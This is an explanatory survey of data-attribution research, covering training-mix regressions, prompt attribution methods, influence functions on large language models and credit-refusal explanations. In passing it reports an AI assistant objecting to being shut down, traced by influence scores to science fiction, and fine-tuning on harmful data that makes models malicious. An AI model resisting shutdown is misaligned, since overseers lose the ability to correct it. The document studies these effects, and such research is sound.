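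*Olmix* (Chen, Murray et al., 2026) describes the procedure that many of these methods share. Developers train proxy models on random mixes, fit a regression that predicts performance from the mix, and choose the mix with the best predicted performance. *RegMix* (2024), for example, used 512 proxy models for 17 domains. It drew the mixes from a Dirichlet distribution, which produces random shares that add up to 1, and centered them on the domains' natural proportions. In eight consecutive runs listed in the paper, the share of general web text ranges from 3% to 55%. But the shares of three small domains, including the Enron emails, round to zero in all eight, so these runs provide almost no information about those domains.

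Chen and colleagues developed Olmix while building Olmo 3, an open language model, and tested the main design choices by training models with a billion parameters. They measured performance in bits per byte, the negative log-probability of the correct answer divided by its length, so lower is better. The number of proxy models required grew in proportion to the number of domains, and they recommend at least three per domain. The regression that worked best was

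predicted bits per byte = c + exp(a₁π₁ + … + a_dπ_d)

where π₁ to π_d are the domains' shares. With 24 domains, it consistently fit best from about 75 proxy models upward, while another formula was better with 25. This may explain why earlier papers disagreed about which regression to use.

The mix with the best predicted performance was not the best in practice. Moving it somewhat toward the natural proportions produced a better model, although the regression predicted a worse one. This is a general risk of optimizing a fitted regression, because the search tends to select points where the regression overestimates performance.

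Developers also have to limit repetition. If code makes up 5% of the available text, a mix with 40% code could require training on each code file eight times. Chen and colleagues therefore cap each domain's share, typically so that no text appears more than four times.

### Why mixes near the natural proportions reveal little

Baniecki, Biecek and Pawelczyk (2026), in *LinMix*, treat the choice of mixes as a problem of experimental design. They put the mixes into a table Π, the design matrix, with one row per proxy model and one column per domain, and fit an ordinary linear regression to the outcomes y:

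β = (Π′Π)⁻¹Π′y

This is the least-squares formula for house prices, with proxy models in place of houses. It has no constant term because the shares in every row add up to 1. If each outcome has a noise variance of σ², the variances of the coefficients add up to σ² times the sum of the diagonal entries of (Π′Π)⁻¹. That diagonal sum depends only on the mixes, so a researcher can compare designs before training any models.

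A regression can learn about a domain only from differences in its share between runs. In a Dirichlet distribution, the share of a domain with a natural proportion of a has a variance of

a(1 − a) / (1 + γ)

where a larger γ keeps the mixes closer to the natural proportions. For a domain with a natural proportion of 10%, the standard deviation is 21 percentage points if γ is 1, but only 1.5 points if γ is 400. The standard error of the domain's coefficient is then roughly 14 times larger, and compensating for that would take about 200 times as many proxy models. In the extreme case, every proxy model has the same mix. All coefficients that predict the right outcome for that mix then fit equally well, as with perfectly collinear features.

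With hundreds of domains, the caps force Dirichlet mixes to stay close to the natural proportions. A small γ produces mixes dominated by a few domains, and the software rejects nearly all of them because they exceed a cap. For 288 domains, the usual settings yielded so few valid mixes that the sampling never finished. Baniecki and colleagues therefore used values of γ between 40 and 4,000.

LinMix samples extreme mixes by putting the domains in a random order and filling each up to its cap until the shares total 100%. Every domain is then at its cap or absent, except at most one that gets the remainder. Suppose the natural proportions are 50% web text, 30% code and 20% mathematics, and no domain may exceed 1.5 times its natural proportion. The caps are 75%, 45% and 30%. Filling mathematics first, then code, then web text gives a mix of 30% mathematics, 45% code and 25% web text. The next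 proxy model uses the reverse order, which gives 75% web text, 25% code and no mathematics.

Baniecki and colleagues prove that if all caps are equal, no other way of choosing mixes is more informative on average. Real domains have unequal caps, which the proof doesn't cover. Treating the caps as equal, they estimate that for 288 domains, the squared error of the coefficients is about four times as large with Dirichlet mixes as with the best possible design.

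### What a domain's coefficient means

Because the shares add up to 1, raising one domain's share lowers others, so only differences between coefficients matter. Moving 1% of the training text from domain j to domain k changes the predicted outcome by 0.01 × (βₖ − βⱼ). The total amount of training text stays the same, so this differs from the effect of deleting text. If a supplier withdrew its documents, the developer would have to train on less text or find a replacement.

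A domain's coefficient is also related to the scores of its documents. Suppose that each document adds its own score to the outcome, as in Ilyas and colleagues' regressions. A run on b documents includes each of the nₖ documents in domain k with probability bπₖ/nₖ. The expected outcome is therefore

Σₖ πₖ × b × (average score of the documents in domain k)

and βₖ is b times that average. A domain can thus have a low coefficient and still contain a few very useful documents.

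### LinMix's results

Baniecki and colleagues divided about 200 billion tokens of web text into 24 domains by topic, and into 288 by topic and format (for example, news or academic writing). They trained 512 proxy models with 30 million parameters on mixes of the 24 domains, and 1,024 with 60 million parameters on mixes of the 288.

With 24 domains, every regression tested fit well on both Dirichlet mixes and LinMix's mixes. With 288 domains and Dirichlet mixes, no regression reached a rank correlation above 0.39 with the outcomes of held-out proxy models. With LinMix's mixes, a linear regression did about as well as the best nonlinear one. Performance on one test varied only a fifth as much between the Dirichlet mixes as between LinMix's, so the Dirichlet mixes gave a regression much less variation to fit.

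The researchers then used the mixes that each method selected to train models with a billion parameters. ARC consists of science exam questions, and HellaSwag asks for the most sensible continuation of a text. These are the accuracies:

| Mix | ARC, 24 domains | HellaSwag, 24 domains | ARC, 288 domains | HellaSwag, 288 domains |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural proportions | 43.7% | 54.3% | 43.6% | 54.1% |
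| RegMix | 49.6% | 56.3% | 44.9% | 54.7% |
| Olmix | 48.6% | 55.0% | 43.5% | 55.0% |
| LinMix | 51.0% | 56.8% | 51.1% | 61.5% |

LinMix has a small lead with 24 domains and a large one with 288. The experiments on models with four billion parameters added mathematics and program code, bringing the total to 40 domains. LinMix's model solved 44.4% of the short programming tasks in MBPP, compared with about 30% for each of the others. On GSM8K, a set of grade-school math problems, it scored 33.7%, compared with 29.4% for Olmix, 21.4% for the natural proportions and 13.5% for RegMix. It also did best on a second programming test and a second math test, neither of which was used to choose the mixes.

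When the researchers fitted a linear regression to the Dirichlet mixes for 288 domains, the language model trained on the resulting mix scored 59.7% on HellaSwag, compared with 55.0% for Olmix and 61.5% for LinMix. Most of LinMix's improvement over Olmix therefore seems to come from using a linear regression and filling the best domains to their caps. Sampling at the extremes added only 1.8 points.

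The other comparison uses HellaSwag and 24 domains. The best mix according to the linear regression contained only four domains, including health and food, and the model trained on it scored 54.3%, no better than with the natural proportions. The linear regression had predicted performance well across the proxy models, but in it the last percentage point of health text adds as much to the predicted performance as the first. The 56.8% in the table comes from a variant with diminishing returns as a domain's share grows, which spreads the mix over eight domains.

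Baniecki and colleagues trained only one model per mix, so some of the smaller differences may be due to chance. The experiment also takes a lot of compute for models of this size. One set of 1,024 proxy models took about 700 GPU-hours, three times as many as training a model with a billion parameters.

### Do the coefficients carry over to large models?

Coefficients from proxy models describe a large model only if the domains affect both in similar ways. Chen and colleagues trained small models and billion-parameter models on the same mixes and compared how the mixes ranked. The rank correlation with the billion-parameter models was about 0.90 for models with 30 million parameters, but 0.73 for those with one million. *RegMix* recommends proxy models with one million parameters, but Chen and colleagues found that its published code builds models with closer to 15 million, a size that also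 worked well in their tests.

Baniecki and colleagues tested the coefficients more directly. They fitted a linear regression to proxy models with 30 million parameters and used it to rank models with 60 and 100 million parameters trained on the same mixes of 288 domains. The rank correlation was at least 0.95 with LinMix's mixes and at most 0.42 with Dirichlet mixes, where the regression had already fit poorly. This is strong evidence that the effects are stable when models become about three times larger.

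The researchers tested only the selected mix on the models with four billion parameters, which were roughly 40 times larger than their proxies. The mix performed well, which suggests that the highest-scoring domains are also useful to the larger models. This doesn't establish that the other domains keep their order in the larger models, or that differences between coefficients stay the same size.

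The effects of domains also appear to change during training. *TiKMiX* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) used influence functions to score whole domains at several points in training. The most helpful domains changed as training went on, and they changed differently in models of different sizes. These scores estimate the effect of slightly more text from a domain at one moment, while LinMix's coefficients cover a complete run, so a domain's overall effect could be stable even if the time when it helps most changes. But proxy models train on far less text than large models, so they may not reach the later stages of training.

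A coefficient can also depend on the particular texts in a domain. Tang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *CAUSALMIX*, studied mixes for fine-tuning and let the coefficients vary with x, a set of statistics about the available text, such as its writing style:

predicted performance = g(x) + θ₁(x) log π₁ + … + θ_d(x) log π_d

They fitted this model to 512 runs of a language model with half a billion parameters, then used it to choose a data mix for a language model with seven billion parameters. If θ varies a lot with x, a coefficient for "mathematics" describes one collection of mathematical texts and may not apply to another supplier's collection.

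### Passages in a prompt

Context attribution avoids the problem of scale because researchers can run the experiment on the model they want to explain, without retraining it. ContextCite, the method of Cohen-Wang and colleagues, works as follows:

1. Split the text in the prompt into passages, usually sentences.
2. Keep or drop each sentence with a probability of one half.
3. Compute the probability p that the model would give its original answer with the remaining sentences.
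4. Convert p to log-odds, as in logistic regression.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4, for example 32 times, and fit a LASSO regression. Its coefficients are the scores.

Users can also score a single statement in the answer by using the probability of that statement in step 3.

In an example about the weather in Antarctica, 32 runs were enough to score 98 sentences. Ordinary least squares couldn't determine 98 coefficients from 32 outcomes. LASSO can succeed because it favors solutions with few nonzero coefficients, and only two sentences mattered much here. Removing both changed the log-odds by about the sum of their separate effects, so a linear regression described their effects well. An answer that draws on dozens of sentences would probably need many more runs.

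Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested ContextCite on two language models and three kinds of task: answering questions about a Wikipedia article, answering questions that require several documents, and summarizing news stories. They removed the one, three or five highest-scoring sentences and measured how much the log-probability of the answer fell. They also computed the linear datamodeling score, dropping random sets of sentences instead of training examples. With only 32 runs, ContextCite matched or beat every alternative on both measures. The alternatives included gradients, text similarity and attention weights, which determine how much a language model draws on each earlier token. Attention weights did nearly as well as ContextCite for one of the models but poorly for the other.

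The linear datamodeling score favors ContextCite somewhat, because ContextCite fits its scores to the same kind of random deletions that the linear datamodeling score uses. A more independent test used instructions hidden in a document, which were known to change the model's answer. ContextCite ranked the hidden text first in more than 95% of cases.

A simpler method is leave-one-out, which removes one passage at a time from the full prompt. Liu, Kandpal and Raffel (2024), in *AttriBoT*, define the score of passage i as

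log p(answer | all passages) − log p(answer | all passages except i)

For 98 sentences, this takes 99 runs of the model. AttriBoT approximates the scores with less computation. It reuses the calculations for the text before the removed passage, which makes the process about 1.6 times faster and leaves the scores almost unchanged. It can also score whole paragraphs first, then score only the sentences in the highest-scoring paragraphs. This works if a paragraph's score is close to the sum of its sentences' scores, and on one set of questions the two had a correlation of 0.97.

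Using a smaller model to score the large model's answer saves the most computation. For a Llama model with 70 billion parameters, the scores from a related model with 8 billion had a correlation of 0.94 with the large model's own scores, and those from a model with 1 billion had a correlation of 0.88. Combining these shortcuts can make AttriBoT more than 300 times faster than exact leave-one-out.

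Liu and colleagues report that AttriBoT can be as accurate as ContextCite with a tiny fraction of the computation. But they measured accuracy by how well each method identified the passages with the highest exact leave-one-out scores, and ContextCite estimates a passage's average effect when about half of the other passages are missing. That average can be very different from the leave-one-out score if passages overlap.

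### Two documents that state the same fact

Suppose a prompt contains two documents that both give the date of a treaty. The probability that the model gives the correct date is 1 if the prompt includes at least one of them and 0 otherwise. Removing only one document leaves the probability at 1, so both leave-one-out scores are 0. Anyone who relied on these scores would wrongly conclude that the answer came from the model's training.

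A regression over all four combinations of documents gives

predicted probability = 0.25 + 0.5s₁ + 0.5s₂

It correctly indicates that both documents matter, and equally. But it predicts 0.25 with neither document, 0.75 with one and 1.25 with both, when the actual values are 0, 1 and 1. Every prediction is off by 0.25, and 1.25 is impossible as a probability. The rank correlation between predictions and outcomes, which is what the linear datamodeling score measures, is still 0.82.

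The coefficients also can't distinguish this case from very different ones. The table compares it with a case where each document independently adds half, and one where the model needs both, for example because one document names the treaty and the other dates it:

| How the documents combine | Neither | One | Both | Leave-one-out scores | Regression coefficients | Error of each prediction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
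| Either is enough | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 and 0 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 |
| Each adds half | 0 | 0.5 | 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 |
| Both are necessary | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 and 1 | 0.5 and 0.5 | 0.25 |

Two inputs interact when the effect of one depends on whether the other is present. Redundancy, where either document is enough, is one kind of interaction. A linear regression estimates only the average effect of each document, so interactions end up in its errors. Leave-one-out scores differ between the three cases, but a redundant document gets the same score as an irrelevant one.

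The average depends on how often the experimenter includes the inputs. If the experimenter includes each treaty document with probability q, independently of the other, each one's coefficient is 1 − q. The coefficient is 0.5 when q is 0.5 and 0.1 when q is 0.9, and it approaches the leave-one-out score of 0 as q approaches 1. Scores from experiments that include different shares of the data are therefore not directly comparable. Ilyas and colleagues also repeated their experiment with 10%, 20% and 75% of the training images, and found that the regressions fitted at each share were better at predicting the effects of some kinds of removal and worse at others.

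With more copies, even the regression assigns little influence to each. If ten documents give the treaty's date and each is present half the time, adding one of them matters only when the other nine are absent. That happens in one of the 512 possible combinations of the other nine, so each coefficient is about 0.002. Baniecki and colleagues note that such coefficients are Banzhaf values, which come from another rule in game theory for measuring players' contributions. Shapley values, which divide the full effect among the documents, would give each one 0.1.

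Adding the product of the two indicators to the regression describes the treaty case perfectly:

probability = s₁ + s₂ − s₁s₂

The coefficient of −1 on the product shows that the documents are redundant; it would be +1 if the model needed both. But including a product for every pair would add 4,753 coefficients for 98 sentences and 41,328 for 288 domains, far more than the number of runs in the experiments on prompts and domains. Wang and colleagues also object to simply adding up the effects of domains. They fit decision trees, which capture interactions but don't produce a simple list of coefficients.

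For a prompt, a more practical approach is to select a few passages with the linear regression and then test all their combinations. Three passages require only eight runs, which would show whether any of them are redundant. Leave-one-out is a poor way to select the passages because it would choose neither treaty document. AttriBoT's shortcut of scoring paragraphs first has the same weakness. If the two statements of the date are in different paragraphs, removing either paragraph changes nothing, and the method could discard both before scoring any sentences.

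## What attribution finds in large language models

Because retraining the largest language models is expensive, studies of them mostly report which training documents score highest. These rankings suggest which documents influence a model, but few have been confirmed by retraining.

### The first scans of large models

In 2023, Grosse and colleagues applied EK-FAC, an approximate influence function, to four Anthropic models with 810 million to 52 billion parameters. The largest network in earlier influence-function work had 300 million. For each question and answer, they looked for the 512-token training passages that most raised the answer's probability.

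"Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions" relied mainly on random samples of the training text, because filtering by shared words misses passages related only in meaning. It estimated from the highest scores in a first scan that about 5 million random passages would usually include ten as influential as the filter's best ten, and then scanned at least 10 million. This was still only a fraction of the training text, so the scan probably missed some passages with even higher scores.

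Influence was concentrated, but not in a handful of passages. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for between 12% and 52% of the positive influence, depending on the question. A score of 1 means adding one more copy of a passage would raise the log-probability of the answer by 1, which multiplies its probability by about 2.7. For eight questions asked of the largest model, no passage scored above 1 and few scored above 0.1, which would multiply the probability by about 1.1. The answers therefore seem to come from many passages together.

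For six famous quotations, the highest-scoring passages always contained the quotation itself, so the scores can detect word-for-word copying. Grosse and colleagues found no clear case of such copying in the ordinary answers they examined.

The most influential passages also changed with the size of the model:

| Answer | Influential passage, 810 million parameters | Influential passage, 52 billion parameters |
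|---|---|---|
| An AI assistant objects to being shut down | Political news containing the words "continue existing" | A story in which the computer Hal pleads with its crew to stay |
| Sales of clips in two months add up to 72 | A legal dispute about clips in an elevator | A calculation of people's average number of friends |
| Justin Bieber is prime minister of Canada (a joke the user asked for) | A post about the band Nickelback, which the answer mentions | Satire about Brexit |

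The researchers selected these examples. They set aside passages whose scores came almost entirely from a few tokens and sometimes showed the second or third most influential passage instead of the first. A test with translations depends less on such choices. The researchers translated two questions and their answers into Korean and Turkish and recomputed the scores of the most influential English passages. In the smallest model, these passages had almost no influence on the translated answers, but their influence grew with model size.

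Another experiment used invented facts. The question was who the first president of the Republic of Astrobia was, and the answer was Zorald Pfaff. Training passages that mentioned the office before the name had high influence scores. Passages that put the name first scored much lower, and deleting the office from them made no further difference, so their remaining influence came from the name alone. Grosse and colleagues caution that in real training, a model might learn a fact from one word order and use it in the other in ways a first-order estimate can't detect.

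Researchers also used attribution to study why an assistant would object to being shut down. The most influential passages were mostly science fiction about lifelike machines, which suggests that the assistant was imitating such stories. This is only weak evidence against the idea that the model plans to preserve itself, because a general ability to plan could come from so many passages that none of them ranks high. The influence scores were also computed for pretrained models, while the answers came from a larger assistant with additional training.

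### Reasoning and factual questions

If a model solves a math problem by recalling the solution, documents that contain the solution should rank high. Ruis, Mozes and colleagues (2024) tested this in *Procedural Knowledge in Pretraining Drives Reasoning in Large Language Models*, using two models from the AI company Cohere, with 7 and 35 billion parameters. They asked each model 40 factual questions and 40 reasoning questions, such as computing (7 − 4) × 7 or the slope of a line through two points. They used EK-FAC to rank 5 million training documents by their influence on each answer.

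They searched the top 500 documents, or 0.01% of the sample, for the answers:

| Model | Factual questions with the answer in the top 500 | Reasoning questions with the answer in the top 500 |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion parameters | 55% | 7.4% |
| 35 billion parameters | 30% | 0% |

The larger model was asked more obscure factual questions, such as what year Yale's Beinecke Library opened, so the drop from 55% to 30% doesn't show that larger models rely less on documents that state a fact.

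For reasoning questions, the influential documents often explained a method. Formulas or program code for computing a slope appeared among the top 100 documents for 16 of 20 slope questions with the smaller model, and for all 20 with the larger one. A document also tended to have similar scores across reasoning questions of the same type, but not across factual questions. This pattern mostly disappeared for control questions that looked like the reasoning questions but required no reasoning. Ruis and colleagues conclude that the models learn procedures from many documents instead of retrieving solutions.

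They discuss a rival explanation, that their sample missed the documents that matter for reasoning because those documents are so rare. They consider this unlikely, partly because documents in the sample that ranked below the top 500 contained intermediate steps for 13 of 20 arithmetic questions.

But those documents may also rank low because the model already predicts their contents with confidence, which makes their loss gradients small. If a model assigns a probability near 1 to 21 after "3 × 7 =", every document containing this product will get a low score, even if the model learned the product from all of them together. The year a library opened appears in fewer documents, and the model probably predicts it with less confidence. The gap between 55% and 7.4% may therefore partly reflect how common and well learned the answers are. This doesn't explain why documents about slopes rank high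 for slope questions, and those high rankings are the stronger part of the evidence for procedures.

Ruis and colleagues checked their scores by retraining on a smaller scale. When they deleted high-scoring examples from the fine-tuning data of a 7-billion-parameter model, its accuracy fell significantly more than when they deleted random examples. This supports using the method on fine-tuning data, but their findings about reasoning concern pretraining data.

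### Stating a fact and influencing its recall

Chang and colleagues scored all of the pretraining text instead of a sample. They trained an 8-billion-parameter model on C4, a collection of 365 million web passages, and used 5,415 factual queries, such as which country a college is in. They compared their gradient method, TrackStar, with the search formula BM25 and with Gecko, a model that compares the meanings of texts.

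Their first measure was whether a method's top ten passages included one that states the fact. The second was influence. Starting from the finished model, they took one more training step on a single retrieved passage and recorded the change in the probability of the correct answer. The table shows the average change for the top ten passages:

| Method | Facts with a supporting passage in the top ten | Change in the answer's probability (percentage points) |
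|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 84.5% | +0.83 |
| Gecko | 82.6% | +0.54 |
| Gradient dot product | 1.5% | +0.04 |
| TrackStar | 51.5% | +2.11 |

BM25 was much better than TrackStar at finding passages that state a fact, but training on TrackStar's passages raised the probability of the answer 2.5 times as much. In a separate test on Wikipedia sentences, training on sentences known to state the fact raised the probability by 0.52 points, compared with 0.90 for those TrackStar chose.

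Many of the passages TrackStar retrieves support an answer indirectly. For a question about a Dutch poet's native language, the top passage said that he was born in Amsterdam. For a question about where an Ethiopian athlete died, the top passage was about a professor with the same first name, and the model may have guessed Addis Ababa from the name. Other passages were irrelevant, such as a gaming podcast for the question of where Cadillac was founded.

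Unlike a score, the extra training step actually intervenes on the model. However, it measures what the model would learn from a passage now, not what it learned the first time. The model may have learned a fact from a passage early on and have nothing left to learn from it. So the test can't establish that passages stating a fact played a minor role in pretraining. *Data Attribution Should Steer Pretraining* (2026) makes the related point that the most influential examples in a model's past are not necessarily the best ones to train on next.

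As models grew from 154 million to 8 billion parameters and trained on more text, TrackStar's top results more often stated the fact, which narrowed the gap between the two kinds of passage. Chang and colleagues suggest that better models may rely more on explicit statements.

### Influence on a concept

A developer often wants to know where a general tendency came from, such as flattery or malice, and not one particular answer. Scoring documents by their effect on one answer tends to favor those that share its wording. Kowal, Paulo and colleagues (2026), in *Concept Influence*, replace the answer with a concept inside the model. Each layer of a network represents a text as a list of numbers a, called activations. Researchers can often find a direction v such that the dot product v′a is high when the text shows a certain trait. The score of a training example z is then

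∇(v′a)′ H⁻¹ ∇L(z)

This is the usual influence function, except that v′a takes the place of the output.

The calculation takes as long as an ordinary influence function, so they also tested two simplifications. Projection Difference compares a training example's answer with the answer that the model would give before fine-tuning:

v′(a for the training answer − a for the model's own answer)

Vector Filter uses v′a for the training answer, without subtracting v′a for the model's own answer as Projection Difference does. Suppose v′a is 3 for a malicious training answer and 2.9 for the model's own answer. Fine-tuning on this example would probably change the model little, but Vector Filter gives it a high score of 3, while Projection Difference gives it 0.1. For 1,000 examples, Concept Influence took 1,170 seconds, Projection Difference took 142 and Vector Filter took 57.

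Fine-tuning takes little enough compute that Kowal and colleagues could check the scores by retraining. They used models with 7 and 8 billion parameters and four datasets in which half of the examples were bad, such as harmful medical advice or insecure code. Training on such narrow material can make a model give malicious answers in unrelated conversations. They used another language model to rate how "evil" the answers were.

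Removing the highest-scoring examples reduced this rating substantially, and Concept Influence worked best overall. Training on only the top 10% to 20% could make a model more malicious than training on the full dataset. Vector Filter did well when the bad examples resembled the test questions, but sometimes failed when they were flawed math solutions. Deletion worked here even though it failed in the experiments on unanswerable questions. One likely reason is that half of the data here was bad by design, so there was a large effect to remove.

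On real conversations, the simplest method did best. Fine-tuning on the full set raised the instruction-following score from 38 to 67 and the evil rating from about 0.5 to 2.3 out of 100. Training only on the 5% that Vector Filter ranked safest also reached 67, with an evil rating of 0.8. All of these evil ratings are very low, so the result is better evidence that the model needed little data than that filtering prevents serious harm.

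These tests cover only fine-tuning data. A concept score also depends on the chosen direction, v. If v mostly tracks violent vocabulary, for example, the method will find documents that teach violent vocabulary, whether or not they make the model malicious.

### Nudging a model toward and away from its own output

Berdoz, Lanzendörfer and colleagues (2026), in *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization*, reverse the usual question. Their method, DABGO, works as follows:

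1. Let the model generate a text.
2. Make one copy of the model and train it for ten steps to make that text more likely.
3. Make another copy and train it for ten steps to make the text less likely.
4. Compute the loss of every training passage under both copies. The score is the absolute difference.

If a passage has a loss of 2.96 under one copy and 3.05 under the other, its score is 0.09.

The reversal works because first-order influence is symmetric. A small step of size c toward the generated text x changes the loss of a training passage z by about

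−c × ∇L(z)′ F⁻¹ ∇L(x)

where F is an approximation to the curvature. Exchanging x and z gives the same number. The effect of the output on a passage can therefore stand in for the effect of the passage on the output. DABGO needs no gradients for the training passages, only their losses, but it has to go through the training data again for each new output. Because the score is an absolute value, it also doesn't tell a user whether a passage made the output more or less likely.

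Berdoz and colleagues tested DABGO on two small models with the design of GPT-2, one trained on Wikipedia abstracts and one on old books. They trained each model for one more step on a method's top ten passages and measured how much the probability of the generated text changed in either direction:

| Method | Wikipedia | Books |
|---|---|---|
| Random passages | 8.8% | 50.0% |
| BM25 | 57.0% | 103.0% |
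| TrackStar | 8.9% | 56.2% |
| Gecko | 29.9% | 215.8% |
| DABGO | 77.7% | 355.1% |

In Berdoz and colleagues' test, the passages TrackStar picked did hardly better than random ones, although its picks had the largest influence in Chang and colleagues' test. Berdoz and colleagues used much smaller models than Chang and colleagues did. They also used whole generated sentences, counted decreases in probability as well as increases, and left out TrackStar's adjustment for patterns common to the questions. A method's ranking in one such test is therefore weak evidence of how it will do in another.

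They also retrained the book model without the 20, 50 or 100 passages ranked most influential for each of four generated texts. Removing the passages chosen by DABGO raised the loss on those texts more than removing those chosen by other methods. This is better evidence than the extra training step, but four texts from a model trained on two million tokens can't establish that DABGO works for large language models.

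### What scores can establish without retraining

Scores from a finished model can still help to decide between explanations. If the model had copied an answer from one document, that document should stand out, as the famous quotations did. Comparing questions also helps, because an error that affects all of them equally can't explain a difference between them. Ruis and colleagues' control questions allow this comparison.

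However, we can't tell from a ranking whether the model would have given the same answer without the top documents, because it may have learned the same thing from others. That may be why accuracy fell so little when Sindlinger and colleagues withheld facts from a model trained on Wikipedia. Without retraining the model, publishers and developers can't use attribution scores to prove whether it needed a publisher's articles.

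Influence scores can also be wrong. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, tested influence functions on several tasks and found that they performed poorly in most settings. They attribute this to errors in approximating the Hessian, to fine-tuning that may not have converged, and to the possibility that a model's parameters change without changing its behavior.

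Agreement between methods can't replace retraining either. Schoenegger and Roth found that, in the cases they examined, different kinds of methods agreed partly because of shared words and the format of the prompt.

### Models with secret training data

Many developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders have no documents to score. Luo, Cui and colleagues (2026), in *LLMSurgeon*, instead estimate the mix of sources from text that the model generates. Their method first trains a classifier to recognize the source of a text, using 5,000 known documents from each source. The classifier makes mistakes, so they measure how often it confuses each pair of sources and record this in a matrix C. They then generate text with neutral prompts, average the classifier's outputs into a list p, and find the shares π that minimize

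‖C′π − p‖²

The shares can't be negative and must add up to 1.

Suppose the only sources are web text and code, and the classifier's average predicted probability of web text is 0.9 on web text and 0.2 on code. If the average on the generated text is 0.76, the share of web text, π, satisfies 0.9π + 0.2(1 − π) = 0.76, so π is 0.8.

The calculation becomes unreliable when two sources are hard to tell apart. Suppose the two probabilities are 0.51 and 0.49 instead. The average is then 0.49 + 0.02π, and an error of 0.005 in that average shifts the estimated share by 25 percentage points. In the example with web text and code, the same error shifts the estimate by less than one point.

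Similar data sources can be hard to tell apart when estimating a model's training mix. C4, for example, was filtered from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. For Meta's LLaMA-1 model with 7 billion parameters, the estimated and documented mixes overlapped by 95.1% when C4 and Common Crawl counted as one source, but by only 42.4% when they counted as separate sources. The overlap was only 30.4% for StarCoder, a model trained on 87 programming languages, some as similar as C and C++.

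Even the high overlap figures are less impressive than they look, because web text dominates most training mixes. The documented mix of OLMo-2, an open language model, is 95.5% web text, so guessing 100% web text would give an overlap of 95.5%. LLMSurgeon reached 89.2%. It did beat this guess for two other OLMo models, with 94.5% against 81.1% and 86.4% against 76.9%. But for the second, it would have badly misled an author who wanted to know how much of the training data came from books, because it estimated their share at 3.4% instead of 12.6%. It also estimated Wikipedia's share at 8.3% instead of 0.04%.

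The estimate also depends on the prompts. With prompts that asked for code, the overlap for the smallest OLMo model fell from 94.5% to 22.7%. Luo and colleagues warn that training a model to follow instructions may also move its output away from the original mix. This limitation is serious because nearly all commercial assistants have had such training.

The share of training text that LLMSurgeon estimates is also different from influence. A website that supplied 0.01% of the training text may be the only source of a particular fact, so removing it could completely change the model's answer about that fact. But removing a tenth of the web text might change very little if the rest covers the same topics.

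## From influence scores to explanations for users

A table of coefficients is of little use to someone who has been refused a loan, and gradient scores don't help a reader who doubts a chatbot's answer. Someone has to turn the numbers into a few sentences or documents, and their choices can change the explanation even if every score is correct.

### From a score to a sentence

Suppose a lender scores applicants with a linear regression. The score falls by 0.4 points for each percent of the credit card limit an applicant uses and rises by 3 points for each year of credit history. One applicant uses 80% of the limit, has a two-year history, and scores 20 points below the pass mark.

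The lender first has to decide which question to answer. The applicant may want to know which features lowered the score, what would have led to approval, or why a short credit history lowers the score at all. The applicant's own features can't answer the last question, because the coefficient for history length was estimated from past borrowers' data.

To find out which features lowered the score, the lender needs a reference. Each contribution is the coefficient times the difference between the applicant's value and the reference value:

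| Reference | Card use | History | Points from card use | Points from history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average approved applicant | 30% | 9 years | −20 | −21 |
| Best values | 0% | 12 years | −32 | −30 |
| Average applicant just above the pass mark | 50% | 5 years | −12 | −9 |
| Average of all applicants | 45% | 7 years | −14 | −15 |

The main reason is the short history when the reference is the average approved applicant, and card use when the reference is the best values.

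The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau (CFPB), which issues the US rules on refusal notices, describes two acceptable references in its *Comment for 1002.9*. One is applicants at or slightly above the pass mark, and the other is all applicants. In this example, the two give different main reasons for the refusal. Lenders may use another method only if its results are substantially similar to those of one of these two. For someone who was refused, people just above the pass mark seem the most useful reference, because their values were just good enough. Comparing the applicant with the best values gives 62 lost points, although the applicant missed the mark by only 20.

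The next step is to group features into units that a person recognizes. Suppose the model has separate columns for bank cards and store cards, which lower an applicant's score by 12 and 8 points, and late payments lower it by another 15. Listed separately, late payments rank above both kinds of card. If the lender combines the two card columns, card use lowers the score by 20 points and ranks above late payments. But grouping can hide effects that cancel out, such as −15 from one column and +14 from another. If the explanation is about training rows, the natural unit may be a supplier or a website, and the lender has to delete all the rows from that source together.

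A long list of reasons needs to be shortened. The CFPB sets no fixed number but considers more than four unlikely to help. The choice of reference matters most at this step because it can determine which reason is left out. The lender could also state how much the list covers, for example "these four reasons account for 50 of the 64 points".

The wording should match what the lender calculated. "Your credit history is seven years shorter than the average approved applicant's, which lowered your score by 21 points" is accurate. "We refused you because of your short history" is misleading, since average card use would also have been enough to reach the pass mark. "A longer history would make you a more reliable borrower" is a causal claim about the borrower, which the regression can't establish.

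Finally, the lender should state the uncertainty. Given the reference, the 21 points are exact, because the lender did use a coefficient of 3. But that coefficient was estimated from a sample of past borrowers. If its standard error is 0.3, the standard error of the history contribution is 2.1 points (7 × 0.3), about twice the gap between the two reasons, so it would be more honest to tell the applicant that both mattered about equally. The recorded data may also be wrong. If the applicant actually used only 30% of the limit, correcting the record would add the missing 20 points. Applicants can spot such errors much more easily when the explanation includes the recorded values.

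### When the scorer is a neural network

If the lender's model is a neural network, the lender also has to choose a method for scoring each feature's influence, such as SHAP or Integrated Gradients, and a way to fill in missing features. Two lenders with the same network could therefore give the same applicant different reasons. Methods that rely on random samples, such as LIME and Kernel SHAP, can also rank reasons with similar scores differently from one run to the next.

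Interactions between features make the scores harder to put into words. Suppose one network subtracts 20 points only if card use is high and the history is short, while another subtracts 20 points if at least one of these problems is present. For an applicant with both problems, SHAP assigns −10 to each feature in both networks if the baseline has neither problem. But the applicant can recover all 20 points by fixing either problem under the first network, and must fix both to recover any under the second. The explanation "Each of these lowered your score by 10 points" doesn't tell the applicant whether to fix one problem or both.

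The lender should therefore change the input and rerun the network, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, before saying what would have happened with a different input. It could also train several networks on the same data and check whether the main reasons stay the same.

Another solution is to use a model simple enough for people to check themselves. The German credit agency SCHUFA now calculates its score by adding up the points for twelve criteria, which gives a total between 100 and 999. For example, a person with no payment problems gets 264 points for that criterion. The twelve criteria replaced about 250 data points, according to PwC Legal. SCHUFA reduced and simplified the criteria so that people could calculate their own scores.

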